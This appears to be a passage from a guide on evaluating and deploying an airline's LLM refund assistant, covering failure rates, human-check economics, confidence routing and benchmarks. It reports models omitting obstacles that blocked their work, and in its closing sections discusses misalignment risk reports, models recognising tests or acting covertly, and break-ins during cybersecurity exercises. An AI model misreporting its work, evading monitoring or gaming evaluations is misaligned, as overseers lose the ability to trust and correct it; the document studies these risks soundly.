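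Huang and colleagues compared the failures that ProbeLLM found in successive GPT and Mistral models. Some groups of failures persisted across versions, while others disappeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 16 groups and GPT-5.2 had five, one of them about a narrow topic in spectroscopy. The drop may partly reflect the method, because GPT-5.2 failed fewer questions, which left fewer failures to group.

The airline should not assume that the next model will still have trouble with three-lookup questions, or that the upgrade has fixed them. It can test the new model on the day it arrives, using the 30 cases with three lookups and the 30 with one. This test is much easier to interpret than the original search because the airline chose the property before seeing any of the new model's errors, and with only one comparison it doesn't have to correct for the 40 properties it might have tried. Finding other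 regions where the new model fails will take another search.

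## Deciding where to use the model and with what checks

The airline now has failure rates for its main slices, with margins of error, and a few failure regions confirmed on fresh cases. For each slice, it can let the new assistant answer alone, have staff check the assistant's draft replies before they go out, or send passengers straight to a clerk.

### The permitted region of use

The *permitted region of use* is the set of slices where the upper limit on the failure rate is low enough, given the harm a failure would do. The airline uses the upper limit instead of the measured rate because a small test can produce a low rate by luck.

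Statistics can't determine what error rate is low enough. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, rejects a single baseline for every application. A medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a customer enquiry tool, so each organisation has to set its own threshold.

Suppose the airline accepts an expected loss of up to $1 for each unchecked reply. Managers set this limit before they see any results, because afterwards they would be tempted to choose one that the assistant meets. The highest acceptable failure rate is $1 divided by the loss from one failure. "Exceptions" are cases where a passenger asks the airline to set aside its usual rules, for example because of an illness.

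| Slice | Loss per failure | Highest acceptable rate | Failures in the test | 95% Wilson interval | May the assistant answer alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | $40 | 2.5% | 6 of 600 (1%) | 0.5% to 2.2% | Yes |
| Exceptions | $200 | 0.5% | 36 of 300 (12%) | 8.8% to 16.2% | No |
| Group bookings | $500 | 0.2% | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.1% | No |

Group bookings stay outside the region even though the model got all 20 test cases right, because 20 cases are too few to show that a $500 failure is rare enough. The airline would need about 1,900 cases without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.2%, so it will probably leave group bookings to its clerks.

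A program also has to recognise a slice before the reply goes out. Suppose 5% of refund requests are exceptions and the sorting program mistakes one in ten of them for ordinary refunds. The replies to those exceptions go out unchecked and lose $24 each on average (12% of $200). Averaged over all unchecked replies, that adds about 13 cents to the 40 cents lost on an ordinary refund. The airline can accept that loss, but it should test the sorting program as well as the assistant.

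For some harms, no rate is acceptable. If the assistant might show one passenger another's booking, for example, the airline can set up the booking system so that the assistant can open only the booking of the passenger it is talking to.

### When a human check pays for itself

Checking a reply before it goes out costs the same whether or not the reply is wrong, so the check is worth most where failures are common and expensive. It pays when

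failure rate × loss per failure × share of failures caught > cost of the check

The loss here is the airline's net saving from catching a failure, after it pays for a correct reply. Suppose a check costs $2 and staff catch 75% of failures, the same share they caught when the airline planted replies with missing deadlines among those they were checking.

| Slice | What an average check saves | Cost | Does it pay? | Failure rate at which it breaks even |
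|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 0.01 × $40 × 0.75 = $0.30 | $2 | No | 6.7% |
| Exceptions | 0.12 × $200 × 0.75 = $18 | $2 | Yes | 1.3% |

Both decisions hold by a wide margin, even under the least favorable estimates. If ordinary refunds fail at 2.2%, the top of their range, a check saves only $0.65. A check on an exception still saves about $13 if exceptions fail at only 8.8%, and almost $13 if the catch rate is 53%, the lowest plausible value.

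Checking every ordinary refund reply could do harm. Suppose a clerk who reads 1,000 of them wrongly "corrects" 1% of the good ones. The clerk would fix seven or eight of the ten failures but spoil about ten of the 990 good replies, so the airline would have spent $2,000 to make the slice slightly worse. The clerk may also catch fewer than 75% of the failures when only one reply in a hundred is wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists automation bias, the habit of trusting what a machine produces, among the human conditions that influence how technical failures unfold.

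The airline should still spot-check a few hundred ordinary refunds a week.

For exceptions, the airline should also compare checked drafts with replies that a clerk writes from scratch. After the check, 3% of the assistant's replies are still wrong, so each case costs $8, made up of $2 for the check and $6 in remaining losses. Suppose a clerk's own reply costs $9 to write and is wrong 2% of the time, which adds $4 in losses for a total of $13. Checked drafts are cheaper, but they mislead ten more passengers in every thousand. The formula includes only the airline's loss of $200 per wrong reply, and a stranded passenger may lose more than that, so managers have to decide whether avoiding those extra errors is worth $5 a case.

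### Routing single replies by the model's confidence

Within a slice, some replies are riskier than others, and a confidence score may help identify them. The assistant can give its confidence as a percentage, or the airline can run each message several times and measure how often the replies agree. The airline then sets a threshold, sends replies that score above it without a check, and passes the rest to staff.

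Two numbers describe the result: the share of cases accepted, meaning those that go out unchecked, and the failure rate among them. Suppose the airline marks 1,000 exceptions and finds 120 failures:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Share accepted | Failures among those accepted | Failure rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| 70% | 90% | 80 of 900 | 8.9% |
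| 85% | 70% | 32 of 700 | 4.6% |
| 95% | 40% | 8 of 400 | 2% |

The confidence scores are informative, but every exception still needs review. Even above 95% confidence, the 2% failure rate exceeds both the 1.3% at which a check breaks even and the 0.5% that the airline accepts for unchecked replies.

The averages in the last column can also hide how often the added replies fail. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 85% raises the average failure rate only to 4.6%, but 24 of the 300 added replies fail, or 8%. The airline should apply the cost rule to the added replies, because those are the ones it is deciding about.

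The assistant's reported confidence is more useful for ordinary refunds, where checking every reply costs more than it saves. Suppose the assistant reports less than 80% confidence in 5% of these replies, and 10% of those are wrong. Checking one of these low-confidence replies saves 0.10 × $40 × 0.75 = $3 on average and costs $2. The other 95% go out unchecked, with a failure rate of about 0.5%, compared with 1% for all ordinary refund replies.

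But confidence can't replace sorting by slice. When two passengers shared a booking, the assistant gave the same wrong answer in all 20 runs, so a confidence score based on agreement between runs would have rated that answer nearly certain. The airline also has to confirm the threshold on cases it didn't use to choose it, and choose a new one for each new model. In the Princeton study, the agents' ability to tell successes from failures improved on one benchmark but not on the other.

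### What a test of guessing shows

Routing works badly if a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test that measures this habit. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and corrects ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

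Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" on this version of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The company's late-October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Carbon's rate at medium effort as 4%, so changing the effort setting can matter as well as changing the model.

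A rate of 59% doesn't mean that Astra gets 59% of the questions wrong. The definition is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate doesn't take correct answers into account. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. It fails to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%, nearly as high as Astra's. Yet no model has a higher net score. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, at 8%. A buyer who looked only at hallucination rates could end up with a model that rarely gives wrong answers but also gives few correct ones.

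The airline can't use any of these percentages in its cost formula. The test measures what a model knows without looking anything up (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), while the airline's assistant can read the booking and the fare rule. The questions are also deliberately hard, and none of them concern this airline's fares.

The test does show that leading models differ enormously in how often they answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. The airline can measure this on its own task by taking 50 cases, removing the relevant fare rule from the system, and counting how often the assistant makes one up instead of handing the passenger over to a person, which is the right response in all 50.

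### Testing again after every change

The airline tests before release, takes random samples afterwards, and adds each confirmed failure to the regression set once it has fixed it. Reliability engineers call a formal version of this loop FRACAS, for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. The loop starts again whenever something changes that could affect the replies:

| What changed | What the airline does |
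|---|---|
| The model | Runs the representative, challenge and regression sets, gives the red team time with it, and rechecks the judge model and the confidence thresholds |
| The assistant's instructions | Runs the regression set, then the representative set |
| A tool or a data format | Runs every case that uses the tool, then the regression set |
| A fare rule | Corrects the answers that depend on the rule, then runs those cases |
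| The passengers | Reweights the slices, takes a new random sample, and writes cases for any new kind of request |

Testing only the part of a system that changed isn't enough. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, though no single component seems to have failed.

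A newer model can be better overall but worse at the task a buyer needs it for. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index but three points lower on its index for coding agents. The main cause was a 14-point drop on one question-answering test, SWE-Atlas-QnA, where Artificial Analysis found Sol more likely than the older model to leave out key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the overall index but none on the coding index.

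OpenAI's own tests had similarly mixed results. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

The two findings come from different tests of different skills, so their resemblance may be a coincidence. But it is reason enough for an airline whose most expensive failures are omitted deadlines to check for omissions first. The airline shouldn't assume that OpenAI's extra instructions would help, because they are part of a coding tool it doesn't use.

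A score can also fall because the test changed. Most models score lower on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience than on the original, and Artificial Analysis attributes this to the removal of easy questions. Scores are comparable only within the same version, and this also applies to the airline's own refreshed cases.

### What official guidance asks for

IMDA's voluntary starter kit draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and on comments from over 60. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and malicious prompts. An organisation picks the risks that apply, sets thresholds, runs the tests, and checks the results against the thresholds.

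IMDA recommends testing the whole application as a user would encounter it, then testing its components to find out why a result was poor. The airline did much the same when it traced wrong answers about shared bookings to the number of lookups. The kit focuses on the period before release, though IMDA calls monitoring after release essential.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its AI risk management framework into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Pan and colleagues report that a newer NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, sets out four stages of evaluation, in which an organisation states its objectives, builds tests for its own context, applies the measurements, and then questions the resulting evidence.

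Pan and colleagues regard such frameworks as a guide to the process but set further requirements for the evidence. They argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and measured results for the exact configuration in service. The evidence no longer applies once the model, the documents or the tools change. They also refuse to compute failure rates from incident reports without a count of how often people used the system. For example, five wrong refunds reported in the news could come from a thousand conversations or ten million.

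The engineers' proposal complements the official guidance fairly well. An airline that followed only IMDA's three steps could pass its own threshold in January and still be quoting the result in June, after two changes of model, unless it also took the advice on monitoring seriously. The expiry rule prevents this and takes little work to adopt. The airline writes the model's version, the date and the conditions that would void the result next to every slice in the permitted region.

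Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, which is stricter than the airline needs. Their rule is sensible for an agent that will act on its conclusions for hours. Bad reasoning about one refund may well produce a wrong answer to the next, but checking the reasoning behind every refund would cost more than the refunds are worth, and a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached the answer. The airline could read the reasoning when it investigates a failure and otherwise mark only the replies.

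They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that it lacks support for an answer and hands the case to a person. Under the airline's stricter rule, a hand-over passes only if the case was marked in advance as needing staff.

### Outsiders judge whether tests can rule out a disaster

All the losses discussed so far have been small enough to add up and average. AI developers face a harder version of the problem when they ask whether their most capable models might cause a catastrophe, because they need confidence about an event they have never observed and must prevent from happening even once.

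In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on several claims, so that it doesn't depend on any one test. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that undetected severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if some of these claims were wrong. It also lists as weak points that its models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

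METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. Its reviewers' best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

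METR had already raised doubts about the tests in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because of evaluation awareness (METR, 2026).

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

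Anthropic and METR agreed about the size of the risk but disagreed about what justified the estimate. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm unnoticed, the estimate gets weaker with every more capable model, even one that passes all the same tests. METR found a sign of this in a companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

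The airline can use the same distinction to its advantage by having its payment system block any refund above $300 unless a clerk approves it. This limits the damage from any mistake, including ones nobody has thought of, and a more capable assistant doesn't make it less effective as long as the assistant can't get around the block.

### Whether all this gives false assurance

Some critics think that thresholds and tests reassure people more than they protect them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to do well on those benchmarks. An auditor can therefore confirm that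 a company followed its procedure without learning whether the model is safe.

Checks can also fail without anyone noticing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found the four break-ins from its cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Staff came across the fourth while gathering material for METR, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no others as serious. The larger search is much better evidence than the first, but it would still miss an incident that showed none of those signs.

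Secrecy also makes it harder for readers outside a company to judge an evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

The objection is weaker against the airline's use of tests, because the airline makes a smaller claim and soon finds out if it is wrong. The claim is that ordinary refunds fail less than 2.5% of the time with this version of the assistant. If the true rate rose to 5%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 failures instead of three. The airline would not have to wait for a disaster to learn that it should not have permitted this use. Without such figures, managers would probably keep using the assistant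 and rely on the demonstrations they had seen.

The critics are largely right about catastrophic or irreversible failures. Spot checks can't correct the estimate of the model's reliability in time to prevent them, and passing a test is weak evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. An organisation facing such failures has to depend mostly on limiting what the model can do, and on not using it where it can't enforce those limits.

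People can also get false assurance in ordinary uses when they apply a result too broadly. A manager who hears that the assistant fails on 1% of refunds may let it handle group bookings, which the airline has barely tested. The list of permitted slices should therefore also include the excluded slices and the reasons for excluding them.

The alarms also need testing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The airline can keep planting errors in the review queue, as it did in its spot checks, and use a program to remove them before they reach a passenger. If staff stop catching them, the 75% figure and every decision the airline based on it are out of date.
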